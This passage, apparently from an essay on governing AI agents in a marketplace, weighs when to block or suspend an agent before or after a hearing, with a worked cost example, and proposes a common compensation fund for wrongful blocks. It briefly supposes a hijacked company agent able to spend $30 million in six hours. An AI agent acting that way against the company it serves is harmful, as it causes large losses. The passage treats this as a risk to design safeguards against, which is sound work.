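| One order above the cap | A delayed sale | Yes, by checking for a newer limit | The money may be gone | After, within minutes |
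| A payment due today | A missed deadline | Often, with one phone call | The money may be gone | Before the deadline, while the payment is on hold |
| A drug for a patient in hospital | Serious illness or death | Often, if a pharmacist is available | Depends on the drug | Before, unless the drug is the greater danger |
| Suspending a company's agent for 14 days | Two weeks of business | Yes, since the facts are in dispute | High at first | After, within 72 hours |
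| Permanent blocking under a rule that takes judgement | Repeated losses for forty companies | Yes | Low | Before |

The fourth row shows why a later hearing can still be worth having. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a company $20,000 a day for 14 days, or $280,000, and there is a 30% chance that the agent is innocent. A hearing would take six hours and cut the chance of a wrongful suspension to 10%. Holding it before the suspension would save an average of $56,000 (20% of $280,000). But the average loss from waiting would be $21 million, because there is a 70% chance that the agent has been hijacked, and a hijacked agent could spend $30 million in six hours.

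Suspending the agent first and holding the hearing on day 3 avoids that loss. The hearing can still save the company eleven days of wrongful suspension, worth $44,000 on average, or almost four-fifths of the hearing's full value. Each further day of delay costs $4,000, and a hearing on day 14 would save nothing.

### Who pays for a mistaken block?

Ackerman would pay innocent detainees in full for the time they lose, because they bear the burden of protecting everyone else. The same argument applies to the buyers who missed the old steel price. If all forty companies split the $120,000 equally, each would pay $3,000, which is probably less than most would pay to have an emergency brake.

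Compensation should come from a common fund, not from the two holders who signed. Holders who might owe $120,000 for an honest mistake will wait until they are certain, and by then the orders will have gone through. But if the fund paid only for wrong refusals, the marketplace would save money by leaving the safeguard in advisory mode, so the fund should also pay part of the loss when holders ignore a clear alarm. Holders who take a bribe should repay everything themselves and lose their seats.

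Some losses will be hard to prove. The new supplier in the captured-pair example can show which orders the gateway refused, but not which customers would have ordered again. The marketplace could set a fixed payment for each day of wrongful blocking and let the arbitrator award more if the supplier has evidence. A small company would benefit more from a modest payment made quickly than from a larger award, because it might close before the award arrived.
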